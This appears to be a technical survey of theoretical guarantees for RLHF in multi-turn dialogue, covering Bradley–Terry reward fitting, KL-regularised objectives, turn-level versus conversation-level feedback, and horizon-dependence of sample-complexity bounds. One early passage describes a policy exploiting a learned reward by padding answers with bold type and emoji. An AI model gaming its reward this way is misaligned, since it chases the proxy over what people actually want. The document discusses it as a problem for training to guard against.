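# Theoretical guarantees for reinforcement learning from human feedback in multi-turn dialogue

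## Fine-tuning on preferences: from one reply to a whole conversation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their output. People compare replies to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict which reply they will prefer, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that its replies score well under those predictions. OpenAI used RLHF for ChatGPT. As Lambert (2025) recounts in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic used it for Claude and Meta for Llama 2 and Llama 3.

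Most early analysis of RLHF dealt with a single exchange, with one prompt, one reply and one judgment. A conversation is harder to analyze because each reply affects what the user writes next, the user is unpredictable, and the judgment may come only at the end. Theorists want to know how much data learning from conversations requires, how fast that amount grows with the number of turns, and what assumptions they need to prove any guarantees.

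### Training on single replies

The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Contractors wrote sample answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Labellers then ranked four to nine replies to the same prompt, which gave between six and 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a score. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce replies with higher scores.

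Turning comparisons into numbers requires an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two replies with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward reply a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make the observed choices most likely, which is the same as minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over pairs with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$.

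The formula depends only on differences between rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every reply to a prompt changes none of the predicted choices, so comparisons cannot determine the reward's absolute level. OpenAI set the level by shifting its reward model so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero. Comparisons are also noisy, since the InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so one comparison carries little information. Some researchers drop the hidden reward and work with the preference probabilities directly.

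A fitted reward is reliable only near the replies that people compared. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, give the example of a policy that fills its answers with bold type and emoji because the learned reward happens to favour them. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this stage:

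$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

A policy here is the rule that gives each reply its probability. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average, over replies drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the old one. It is zero when the two policies agree. A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to its starting point and a small one lets it chase reward. For a single reply the optimum has a closed form, $\pi^\star(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose the reference policy splits evenly between a reply worth 1 and a reply worth 0. At $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy gives the better reply 73% of the time, and at $\beta = 0.1$ practically always. (Direct preference methods run this formula backwards and train the policy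 without a separate reward model.)

In reinforcement learning terms, this setup is a contextual bandit. In each round, the learner sees a context, takes one action and receives a reward. Here the context is the prompt and the action is the whole reply. The next prompt is drawn from a dataset, so the reply doesn't affect it. The horizon $H$, the number of decisions per round, is 1, so the learner doesn't need to plan ahead.

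### The conversation as a decision process

*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) sets out the multi-turn version. A turn is one assistant reply together with the user message it answers. At turn $h$, the state $s_h$ is the whole transcript so far, $(x_1, y_1, \dots, x_{h-1}, y_{h-1}, x_h)$, ending with the user's latest message. The policy generates a reply $y_h$ with probability $\pi(y_h \mid s_h)$. The user then answers with a message $x_{h+1}$, modeled as a random draw from a distribution $T(\cdot \mid s_h, y_h)$, and both messages are added to the transcript. After $H$ turns, a rater scores the finished conversation or, as in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024), compares it with a second conversation that began from the same prompt, which requires two full conversations for each binary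 answer.

This is a finite-horizon Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to predicting the next one. *DRIFT* (2026), a paper on multi-turn training, points out that this holds strictly when the state is the full history. But states then hardly ever recur, since two transcripts that differ in one word are different states, so a theorem whose bound depends on the number of states is no use here without further assumptions. The Markov property can also fail in practice. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, notes that long interactions may outgrow the model's context window, after which the model works from a truncated or summarised history.

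The probability of a whole conversation is a product:

$$p_\pi(\tau) = \rho(x_1)\,\prod_{h=1}^{H} \pi(y_h \mid s_h)\;\prod_{h=1}^{H-1} T(x_{h+1} \mid s_h, y_h),$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of first prompts. Training changes only the $\pi$ factors. The user's factors are the same under the new policy and the reference policy, so they cancel in the ratio inside the KL divergence. Lang and colleagues prove the resulting identity: the divergence between two policies over whole conversations equals the expected sum of their divergences at the individual turns. A fixed amount of drift per turn therefore costs ten times as much over ten turns.

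Write $r_h$ for the reward at turn $h$. When the only label is a score at the end, every $r_h$ before the last is zero. The expected reward of a policy is $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_{h=1}^H r_h]$. Three related quantities describe a conversation already under way:

$$V_h^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h'=h}^{H} r_{h'} \,\Big|\, s_h = s\Big],$$

$$Q_h^\pi(s,y) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h'=h}^{H} r_{h'} \,\Big|\, s_h = s,\, y_h = y\Big],$$

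$$A_h^\pi(s,y) = Q_h^\pi(s,y) - V_h^\pi(s).$$

The value $V$ is the reward still to come from transcript $s$ if the policy chooses all the remaining replies. The Q-function is the same quantity when the next reply is $y$ and the policy chooses the replies after that. The advantage $A$ is how much better $y$ is than the policy's average reply at that point, so it averages to zero over the policy's own replies. All three depend on $\pi$, because how much reward a reply leads to depends on what the assistant does afterwards.

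One could also treat each token, the word fragment that a language model emits at each step, as a decision. In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compare this description with the reply-level one. Within a reply, the token-level process is deterministic because the next state is the old text plus the new token. Between replies, a whole block of outside text arrives at once. They argue that this mixture makes it harder to train the network that estimates $V$, so they prefer to treat the reply as one action.

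The choice matters a great deal when reading theorems. Ten replies of 200 tokens make a horizon of 10 in turns and 2,000 in tokens, so a bound that grows with $H^2$ is 40,000 times larger when $H$ counts tokens. The turn-level description has a shorter horizon but a vastly larger set of possible actions. From here on, $H$ counts turns unless tokens are specified.

### Ten turns, two kinds of reply

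A conversation with $H = 10$ turns illustrates the later bounds. At each turn the assistant gives either a good reply or a bad one, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible patterns of replies. The user's messages vary but do not affect the score.

In the sum version, the score is the number of good turns, from 0 to 10. In the all-or-nothing version, the score is 1 if all ten turns are good and 0 otherwise, as when a single wrong step ruins a technical support conversation. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren, 2026) studies a general class of problems, including the all-or-nothing version, in which the outcome is a nonlinear function of hidden per-step rewards.

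The best policy is the same in both versions, but a learner starting from a policy that picks each reply by a fair coin toss faces very different numbers:

| Under the coin-toss policy | Sum | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score $J$ | 5 | 1/1,024 |
| $Q$ of a good first reply | 5.5 | 1/512 |
| $Q$ of a bad first reply | 4.5 | 0 |
| Advantage of a good first reply | 0.5 | 1/1,024 |
| Advantage of a good tenth reply after nine good ones | 0.5 | 0.5 |

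In the sum version, a good reply has the same value at any turn, but in the all-or-nothing version its value is very small at the start and doubles with every further good turn. Two imperfect conversations have equal reward in the all-or-nothing version, so under Bradley–Terry the rater chooses between them at random. Only about one random pair in 512 contains a perfect conversation.

The two versions also differ under a KL penalty. With the coin-toss policy as reference and $\beta = 0.144$, each turn in the sum version is a separate bandit problem, and the optimal policy gives the good reply with probability 0.999. In the all-or-nothing version, the one perfect pattern has weight $e^{1/\beta} \approx 1{,}037$ against 1,023 others of weight 1, so the optimal policy completes a perfect conversation only about half the time. A policy that always completes a perfect conversation has a divergence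 of $10 \ln 2 \approx 6.9$ from the reference in either version, but it gains 5 points over the reference in the sum version and less than 1 in the all-or-nothing version.

### Judging one turn at a time

Treating each turn as a separate single-reply problem can undervalue replies that only help later in the conversation. In this shortcut, raters read a transcript and choose the better of two next replies, and the model is trained on their choices. The standard counterexample is a clarifying question, which raters may rank below an immediate answer even when it would lead to a better conversation.

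In the test environment of *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026), built from shopping dialogues, a user refers to an item ambiguously ("that jacket") and the assistant either names an item or asks about one of its attributes. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses 1 and each question subtracts 0.1. With two candidate jackets, a guess is right half the time and has an expected score of 0. If one question identifies the right jacket, asking first and then answering earns 0.9. But at the turn when it is asked, the question has only lost 0.1, so a rater who sees only that turn has reason to prefer the guess.

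The rater compares immediate rewards, $-0.1$ against 0, but should compare Q-values, 0.9 against 0. The 0.9 assumes that the assistant uses the user's reply. If it ignores the reply and guesses, the question is worth $-0.1$. Lang and colleagues point out more generally that later actions can dramatically change the quality of an earlier one, so a rater cannot judge it without seeing how the conversation unfolds. A blanket bonus for questions would not help either, because about two-thirds of the original training episodes in Khebour and Krishnaswamy's data are unambiguous, and in those a question only lowers the reward by 0.1.

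Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this happens in RLHF. They gave two leading models of the time a question that depended on the meaning of "football", and both assumed one meaning. They speculate that annotators rank only the next turn and favour a complete but presumptuous answer. As a remedy, they assign the preference after the user has replied and the assistant has answered again. Training on these "double-turn" preferences improved F1, a measure of how well the answers matched what different users meant, by 4 to 5% over standard labels on three base models. Because the users were simulated, the experiment is stronger evidence that the timing of the label matters than that the proposed explanation holds for commercial models.

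Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) state in *CollabLLM* that, for conversations of any length, a higher sum of single-turn rewards need not mean a higher reward for the finished conversation. For example, an assistant helping to write an article might draft a good introduction and a good conclusion that do not fit together. To score a reply, they estimate $Q$ by simulating how the conversation continues and averaging the final reward. On a document-editing task, rewards calculated by simulating one to three turns ahead worked better than rewards for the immediate reply. In a study with 201 people, the resulting models raised user satisfaction by 17.6%, but the study compared whole systems, so it cannot isolate the effect of looking ahead.

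Another shortcut is to optimise only the last reply and treat everything before it as a long prompt. Gao and colleagues object that the earlier turns in the training data come from a different policy. Once deployed, the model has to continue transcripts it wrote itself, which may look quite different from those in the training data. Statisticians call this mismatch covariate shift. In the ten-turn case, this method trains only the tenth reply.

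### What a guarantee promises

A guarantee is a theorem about how well a learning procedure will do. There are several kinds, and the same procedure can have a good result of one kind and a bad result of another.

Suboptimality is the gap $J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi)$ between a comparison policy $\pi^\star$ and the learned policy $\hat\pi$. Sample complexity is the amount of data needed to make this gap small. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) defines it as the number of episodes $N(\varepsilon,\delta)$ after which the gap is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). The meaning of $\varepsilon$ depends on the scale of the reward. For example, a gap of 0.5 is half a bad turn per conversation in the sum version, but a failure in every second conversation in the all-or-nothing version.

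The strength of a guarantee also depends on the comparison policy. Zhao and colleagues prove that single-reply RLHF needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ samples for small $\varepsilon$, where earlier analyses had $1/\varepsilon^2$. Halving the error then requires about twice as much data instead of four times as much. But their objective includes the KL penalty, and their comparison policy is the one that maximises this penalised objective. In the all-or-nothing case at $\beta = 0.144$, a policy could match that optimum exactly and still spoil about half its conversations.

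Regret, a measure for learners that improve while in use, adds up the suboptimality of every policy played over $T$ rounds. If 10,000 conversations each either succeed or fail, a regret of 100 could come from a policy that fails 1% of the time throughout, or from a learner that is perfect except for 100 total failures. A regret bound doesn't specify when those failures occur. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (2017) observes that PAC bounds, by contrast, restrict mistakes only at one chosen accuracy, and that many PAC algorithms stop learning once they reach it. The paper proposes a guarantee called uniform-PAC, which bounds the number of rounds worse than $\varepsilon$ for all $\varepsilon$ at once and also implies low regret.

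Even that allows a terrible policy in some late round, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*. Their stricter criterion bounds the suboptimality of every round by a quantity that shrinks over time, in the worst case no faster than about $1/\sqrt{t}$. This is arguably the guarantee one would want for an assistant that learns from live users. Liu and colleagues show that many existing elimination algorithms for bandits, which drop options once the data rule them out, meet the criterion at close to the best possible rate, but that optimistic algorithms, which keep trying whatever might still turn out best, cannot achieve that rate.

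Lang and colleagues prove that the sequence of policies their algorithm produces converges to a Nash equilibrium, here a policy that no other policy beats in head-to-head comparison. Convergence alone does not establish how many human comparisons the algorithm needs to approach that equilibrium.

Gao and colleagues' theorem shows how much the wording can carry. After $T$ updates, at least one of the policies produced along the way satisfies

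$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\pi_t) \le O\Big(H\sqrt{1/T} + H\sqrt{C_s\, C_y\, \epsilon}\Big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is now the average squared error of the regression inside each update, and $C_s$ and $C_y$ measure how well the training conversations cover those of $\pi^\star$. $T$ counts updates, so running longer shrinks the first term and leaves the second where it is. The theorem does not identify the good policy among the $T$, and it assumes the regression error is small without counting the conversations needed to make it so. And $J$ is the expected score under a reward model that Gao and colleagues take as given. If that model misjudges conversations, the bound still holds, for the wrong reward.

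## What a long horizon costs when every turn is scored

If a rater scores every turn of a conversation as it happens, the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning, and theorists know fairly precisely how much data it takes. Their results are the natural benchmark for learning from preferences, where the learner gets much less information. But the same theorem can seem to show that long conversations require little data or a prohibitive amount, depending on the units of the reward, so this section starts with the units.

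### Two scales for the reward

Most papers let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, so a conversation of $H$ turns can score anything from 0 to $H$. Others cap the total at 1. Dividing every reward by $H$ converts the per-step scale to the unit-total scale and shrinks every gap between policies by the same factor, so a gap of $\varepsilon$ on the unit-total scale is $\varepsilon H$ on the per-step scale. A bound stated on the per-step scale can therefore be converted to the unit-total scale by replacing $\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon H$.

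For example, Ren proves that a learner who gets only one score per conversation needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ conversations on the per-step scale. On the unit-total scale this becomes

$$\frac{H^4}{(\varepsilon H)^2} = \frac{H^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Changing the meaning of $\varepsilon$ doesn't change the amount of data. Ren's baseline for a learner who sees a reward at every turn goes from $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ to $H/\varepsilon^2$. The table gives the number of conversations needed for a gap of 5% of the maximum score, ignoring constants, logarithms and all other factors except $H$ and $\varepsilon$.

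| | Per-step scale | Unit-total scale | $H = 10$ | $H = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No real dependence on $H$ | $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 400 | 400 |
| A score at every turn | $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ | $H/\varepsilon^2$ | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| One score per conversation | $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ | 40,000 | 4,000,000 |

So a factor of $H^2$ on the per-step scale only reflects a change of units. But the choice of which gap to hold fixed as conversations get longer does matter. In the sum version of the ten-turn example, a 5% gap is half a bad turn out of ten, and at $H = 100$ it is five bad turns. A developer who still wants at most half a bad turn in a hundred needs $\varepsilon = 0.005$. With a score at every turn, that takes 4 million conversations, compared with 40,000 for a 5% gap. These figures count conversations, and 4,000 ten-turn conversations contain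 40,000 turns to score.

The unit-total scale also allows problems that dividing by $H$ can't produce. Division leaves each turn worth at most $1/H$, as in the sum version, where a good turn becomes worth 0.1. A cap on the total alone lets the whole reward arrive at once, as it does on the last turn of the all-or-nothing version. An older theorem for the per-step scale still covers that case, because every reward lies between 0 and 1. But its factor of $H^2$ stays, because the total is already capped at 1 and there is no division by $H$ to cancel it. *Is Long Horizon RL More Difficult Than Short Horizon RL?* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with $S$ states and $A$ actions, where a bound of $SA/\varepsilon^2$ for evenly spread rewards becomes $SAH^2/\varepsilon^2$ when only the total is capped.

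### Where the remaining factor of H comes from

When every turn is scored, one factor of $H$ remains after converting from the per-step scale to the unit-total scale. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* for a learner exploring an environment that has a small table of states and may respond differently at each step. Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities, adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, and acts on the resulting optimistic values. It needs about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes on the per-step scale, or $SAH/\varepsilon^2$ on the unit-total scale, where an episode is one complete run, such as one conversation. At any accuracy, no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

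The product $SAH$ is simply the number of combinations of state, action and step, and each combination has its own probabilities to learn. With 100 states, two actions and ten steps there are 2,000 of them, which at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ means roughly 800,000 episodes. Exploration is not to blame, since a learner with a simulator that it can query at any state and action needs the same order of data. (Earlier algorithms reached the optimal rate only after a warm-up period. For these numbers the best of them needed something like 20 million episodes first.)

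If the environment responds the same way at every step, only $SA$ state-action combinations remain, so $SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes might be enough regardless of episode length. A contextual bandit with $S$ contexts needs the same number.

### Are long horizons harder at all?

People regard long horizons as very challenging, but Jiang and Agarwal (2018) observed in *Open Problem* that the best sample-complexity bounds depended only superficially on the horizon $H$. They suspected that technical assumptions were hiding the difficulty. One was that rewards are spread evenly over the steps. Another, as Wang and colleagues explain, was that the error $\varepsilon$ is below $1/H$, the only range in which the bounds were optimal. In a 100-turn conversation, this means an error smaller than a single turn's share of the score. Jiang and Agarwal asked whether one could prove a lower bound that grows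 polynomially with $H$ without these assumptions, and conjectured linear growth. At the time, every known upper bound in this setting grew at least linearly with $H$, while no known lower bound grew with $H$.

The conjecture is false. The results below all assume a small table of states, transitions that stay the same at every step, and non-negative rewards that total at most 1.

Zanette and Brunskill (2019), in *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge*, got part of the way. Over $K$ episodes, their algorithm has regret of order

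$$\sqrt{SAK} + \sqrt{S}\,SAH^2(\sqrt{S}+\sqrt{H}).$$

The leading term, which grows with $K$, does not depend on the horizon. But with ten states, two actions and 100 steps, the "lower-order" term is about 8 million, and the leading term exceeds it only after about 3.5 trillion episodes.

A year later, Wang and colleagues refuted the conjecture with an algorithm that needs a number of episodes polynomial in $S$, $A$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $\log H$. Its dependence on $S$, $A$ and $\varepsilon$ was worse, at roughly $S^5A^4/\varepsilon^3$, and they left open whether the $\log H$ factor was necessary. Li, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that it isn't, because $(SA)^{O(S)}\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^5$ episodes suffice with probability $1-\delta$ for any $H$. That bound is exponential in the number of states, so it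 settles little beyond whether dependence on $H$ is necessary in principle.

The latest step is Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*. Ignoring logarithms of quantities other than $H$, they prove regret of

$$\sqrt{SAK} + S^8A^3,$$

with no $H$ anywhere. For large $K$ this matches the lower bound for contextual bandits, so in this setting a long chain of decisions is eventually no harder to learn than the same number of isolated ones. "Eventually" is a long time, however. With ten states and two actions the constant term is 800 million, and since an episode is worth at most 1, the bound says nothing until there have been at least that many episodes. An earlier bound that Zhou and colleagues list for comparison has $S^2A\log H$ in place of $S^8A^3$, which is about 900 for the same table at $H = 100$. For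 any horizon a developer will meet, paying the logarithm is much the better deal. Whether the large constant term is avoidable is still open, and a proof that some of it is necessary would separate long-horizon learning from bandits after all, at least for limited data.

### Why longer episodes can pay for themselves

A longer episode offers more chances for errors to compound, but it also contains more data. When states recur, these two effects can cancel.

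Wang and colleagues exploit this by reusing old data. For every pair of state and action, their algorithm keeps a list of the next states and rewards it has observed. To evaluate a new policy, it starts from the first state, looks up the policy's action there, takes the next unused entry from that pair's list, moves to the recorded state and repeats. If no list runs out, the simulated episode has exactly the same distribution as a real one under the new policy. When too many simulations run out of entries, the algorithm runs the policy for real and stores the results. This can't happen often, because a policy that exhausts the lists must visit some pair more frequently than all the policies before it. The number of episodes therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies under evaluation, and for a suitably chosen set of candidates that logarithm grows like $\log H$.

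Li and colleagues show why the errors don't accumulate. Suppose a state-action pair leads to either of two states with probability 1/2, and an episode visits it 100 times. A hundred samples give the probability to within about ±0.05, so suppose the learner's estimates are 0.55 and 0.45. The standard analysis adds up the error over all the steps, which allows the estimated value to be off by 100 times the single error. But a typical episode goes each way about 50 times. The estimated probability is therefore too high by a factor of $1.1^{50} \approx 117$ for one set of moves, and is $0.9^{50} \approx 1/194$ of the true value for the other. The product of these factors is $0.99^{50} \approx 0.6$, so the estimated probability of the whole episode is within a constant factor of the true one. With 10,000 visits and 10,000 samples the factor is still 0.6, and ten times as many samples bring it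 to 0.95 in either case.

Capping the total reward at 1 also limits the reward for any state-action pair that an agent can revisit within an episode. The agent may be able to repeat the same loop many times, which would push the total above 1 unless the reward per visit were very small. Li and colleagues prove that the reward for such a pair is at most $2S/H$ per visit, where $S$ is the number of states and $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. With five states and 100 steps, the limit is 0.1.

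One complication remains even when the environment behaves the same way throughout, because the value of a state depends on how many steps are left. A learner needs its transition estimates to be accurate for $H$ different value functions, and the usual way of guarding against an error in any of them costs a factor of $\log H$. Zhou and colleagues observe that with non-negative rewards the optimal value of each state can only fall as time runs out. Round the values of ten states down to multiples of 0.1, and the whole sequence passes through at most 101 different lists of values, whether $H$ is 100 or a million. (Their actual construction is more delicate, since plain rounding can create variance that wasn't there before.)

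### Transcripts almost never recur

A dialogue formally satisfies the assumption that transitions are the same at every step if the state is the whole transcript. The transcript reveals the turn number, so a single function from transcripts to the user's next message covers every turn. But the number of states, $S$, then grows exponentially with the number of turns.

Suppose that in the ten-turn example the user picks one of two messages each time. There are two possible transcripts at the first turn, eight at the second and 699,050 over all ten turns. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a leading term of $SA/\varepsilon^2$ is then about 560 million conversations. Over 20 turns there are more than 700 billion transcripts. So the "horizon-free" bound grows exponentially with the horizon, and $H$ is absent from the formula only because $S$ already depends on it.

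The mechanism also fails in dialogue. Each transcript in a conversation is longer than the last, so none can recur, there are no loops, and the limit of $2S/H$ on a single turn's reward doesn't apply. Transcripts rarely recur between conversations either. If two conversations open with the same message, and both the assistant and the user choose between two replies by coin toss, the chance that they still share a transcript at the tenth turn is one in 262,144. With real language they will usually have diverged by the second turn, so almost all of the lists that Wang and colleagues' simulator draws on would be empty. Li and colleagues assume that $H$ is at least of order $S\log S$, which is where their result improves on earlier ones, but in a ten-turn dialogue with hundreds of thousands of states $H$ is far smaller than that.

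States would recur again if they were described more briefly. In the sum version no history matters, so one state is enough. In the all-or-nothing version the learner needs to know whether an earlier turn has spoiled the conversation and, because the reward arrives only at the end, the number of the current turn. That makes 19 states for ten turns and 199 for 100, and the leading term falls to around 15,000 and 160,000 conversations respectively. The number of conversations now grows roughly linearly in $H$, much as in Zhang and colleagues' bound for environments that change from step to step. But these summaries work because the example specifies exactly what affects the score. For a real user, somebody would have to know which parts of the history can be safely discarded.

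### Sharing a model instead of a state

Language models generalise across transcripts that are similar without being identical, and there are horizon-free theorems for learners of this kind. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds*, replace the table of states with a class $\mathcal{P}$ of candidate models of the environment. For a dialogue, these would be candidate models of the user. The learner finds the candidate under which the logged data are most likely, keeps all others that fit nearly as well, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case value among them. After $K$ logged conversations, its gap to a comparison policy is of order

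$$\sqrt{\frac{C\,\mathrm{Var}\,\log(|\mathcal{P}|/\delta)}{K}} + \frac{C\log(|\mathcal{P}|/\delta)}{K},$$

where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of the comparison policy's total reward and $C$ measures how well the data cover that policy. Neither $S$ nor $H$ appears. A million candidates with $\delta = 0.05$ contribute a factor of only 17. In both versions of the ten-turn example the perfect policy always gets the same score, so the variance is zero and the gap shrinks like $1/K$.

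This seems a much more promising route for dialogue than counting states, since one set of weights can model the user at every turn. Without that sharing, the linear dependence on $H$ returns. Choosing separately among a million models at each of ten turns gives $10^{60}$ combinations, and the logarithm of that number is ten times the logarithm of a million. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows the same pattern in imitation learning, where the learner copies an expert and sees no rewards. For a deterministic expert whose policy belongs to the class $\Pi$, it bounds the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, between whole trajectories of the copy and the expert by $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$ after $n$ demonstrations. Trajectory length affects this bound only if it enlarges the class.

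The guarantee for user models requires the true user to be one of the candidates, and $C$ can itself grow exponentially with the number of turns when the state is the transcript. The guarantee also assumes that the reward function is known. Zhou and colleagues make the same assumption, remarking in a footnote that learning the reward is not a main obstacle in reinforcement learning. That is reasonable when the environment provides a numerical reward after every step, but in RLHF the learner has to infer the reward from people's choices.

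## Learning a reward from comparisons of whole conversations

The simplest way to infer a reward from people's choices is to assume that it is a weighted sum of known features and estimate the weights by logistic regression. The error bound for this method is well understood, but if total reward grows with the number of turns $H$, the bound grows exponentially with $H$. This is because a rater's choice between two conversations with very different rewards is so predictable that it gives almost no information about the weights.

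### From choices to weights

Describe each turn by $d$ numbers, its feature vector $\phi(s_h,y_h)$, and add these vectors up over the conversation $\tau$:

$$\phi(\tau) = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\phi(s_h,y_h), \qquad r(\tau) = \langle\theta,\phi(\tau)\rangle.$$

The learner knows the features and has to learn the weights $\theta$. In the sum version of the ten-turn example, one feature is enough. It equals 1 for a good reply and 0 for a bad one, so $\phi(\tau)$ is the number of good turns and $\theta$ is the reward for each one. If early turns might matter more, the learner could use ten features, one per position.

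A rater compares $\tau_i$ with $\tau_i'$, which began from the same prompt. Write $u_i = \phi(\tau_i)-\phi(\tau_i')$ for the difference in features, and let $o_i$ be 1 if the first conversation wins and 0 if it loses. The maximum-likelihood fit is the same as for single replies, with $\langle\theta,u_i\rangle$ as the reward gap:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\|\theta\|\le B}\; -\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[o_i\log\sigma(\langle\theta,u_i\rangle) + (1-o_i)\log\sigma(-\langle\theta,u_i\rangle)\Big].$$

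This is logistic regression without an intercept. The loss is convex, so standard software can find the minimum. One label isn't enough to tell which turn decided the comparison, but with many pairs that differ at different turns, the regression can estimate each turn's contribution. If every good turn is worth 1 and the pairs come from the coin-toss policy, the usual large-sample formula gives a standard error of 0.1 for a single shared weight after about 400 comparisons, and for each of ten separate weights after about 1,600.

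Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give a bound that holds at any sample size. For single replies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^\star\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n u_iu_i^\top.$$

Here $\theta^\star$ is the true weight vector, $\|v\|_M$ means $\sqrt{v^\top M v}$, $C$ is a constant and $\lambda$ is a small positive number. The weights that satisfy the inequality form an ellipsoid around $\hat\theta$, which is narrower in directions where the compared replies differed more often. If no pair differed in politeness, for example, only the assumption $\|\theta\|\le B$ limits the weight of politeness.

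The curvature constant $\gamma$ is the smallest slope that the sigmoid can have at any reward gap the assumptions allow. If feature vectors have length at most $L$, the gap between two replies is at most $2LB$, and the proof uses

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{2+e^{-2LB}+e^{2LB}}.$$

At the true weights, the gradient of the average loss is only sampling noise, of size about $\sqrt{d/n}$. The loss has curvature at least $\gamma$ in every direction that the data cover. Its minimum is therefore within roughly $\sqrt{d/n}/\gamma$ of the true weights, and the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows like $1/\gamma^2$.

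For whole conversations, Zhu and colleagues put the summed features in place of single ones. A sum of $H$ vectors can be $H$ times as long, so the same argument gives

$$\gamma_H = \frac{1}{2+e^{-2HLB}+e^{2HLB}}.$$

(The paper's lemma omits the growing term $e^{2HLB}$. This must be a misprint, because without that term the constant would be at least 1/3, and the slope of a sigmoid never exceeds 1/4.) If two replies can differ by at most 1 in reward, $\gamma$ is 0.197 for one turn and 0.000045 for ten. The factor $1/\gamma^2$ is then 26 for one turn and 485 million for ten.

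An accurate estimate in this sense doesn't guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which the policy that maximises the estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expectation, however large the sample. A pessimistic policy, chosen after lowering the estimated reward of whatever the data cover poorly, has suboptimality of at most the right-hand side of the bound times a coverage term. For conversations, the proof also assumes that the learner knows how users respond to every reply. A matching lower bound shows that the dependence on $d$ and $n$ is optimal for single replies, but it doesn't contain $\gamma$, so it leaves open whether the exponential factor is necessary.

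### Why a large gap carries little information

The slope of the sigmoid at a reward gap $z$ is $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, which is close to $e^{-|z|}$ for large gaps. It is 0.25 at $z=0$, about 0.0066 at $z=5$ and 0.000045 at $z=10$. Theorists call this flattening "saturation".

At a gap of 5, the rater picks the worse conversation about once in 150 comparisons, and at a gap of 10, about once in 22,000. So after 1,000 comparisons at a gap of 10, the better conversation has most likely won every time, as it would have at a gap of 12 or 20. Measuring a gap $z$ to a standard error of 0.5 takes $4/\sigma'(z)$ comparisons, which is 16 for a gap near zero, 600 for a gap of 5 and 88,000 for a gap of 10.

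These numbers grow like $1/\gamma$, while the bound above grows like $1/\gamma^2$, because Zhu and colleagues' proof allows for noise of size 1 in every label. Predictable labels have less noise, since a label's variance is also $\sigma'(z)$, and a finer analysis can use this to remove one factor of $1/\gamma$. The remaining factor is still exponential in the number of turns $H$ if each turn can add at most 1 to the reward, since the largest gap is then $H$ and the smallest slope is about $e^{-H}$. At 20 turns, measuring the largest gap to the same standard error takes about 2 billion comparisons.

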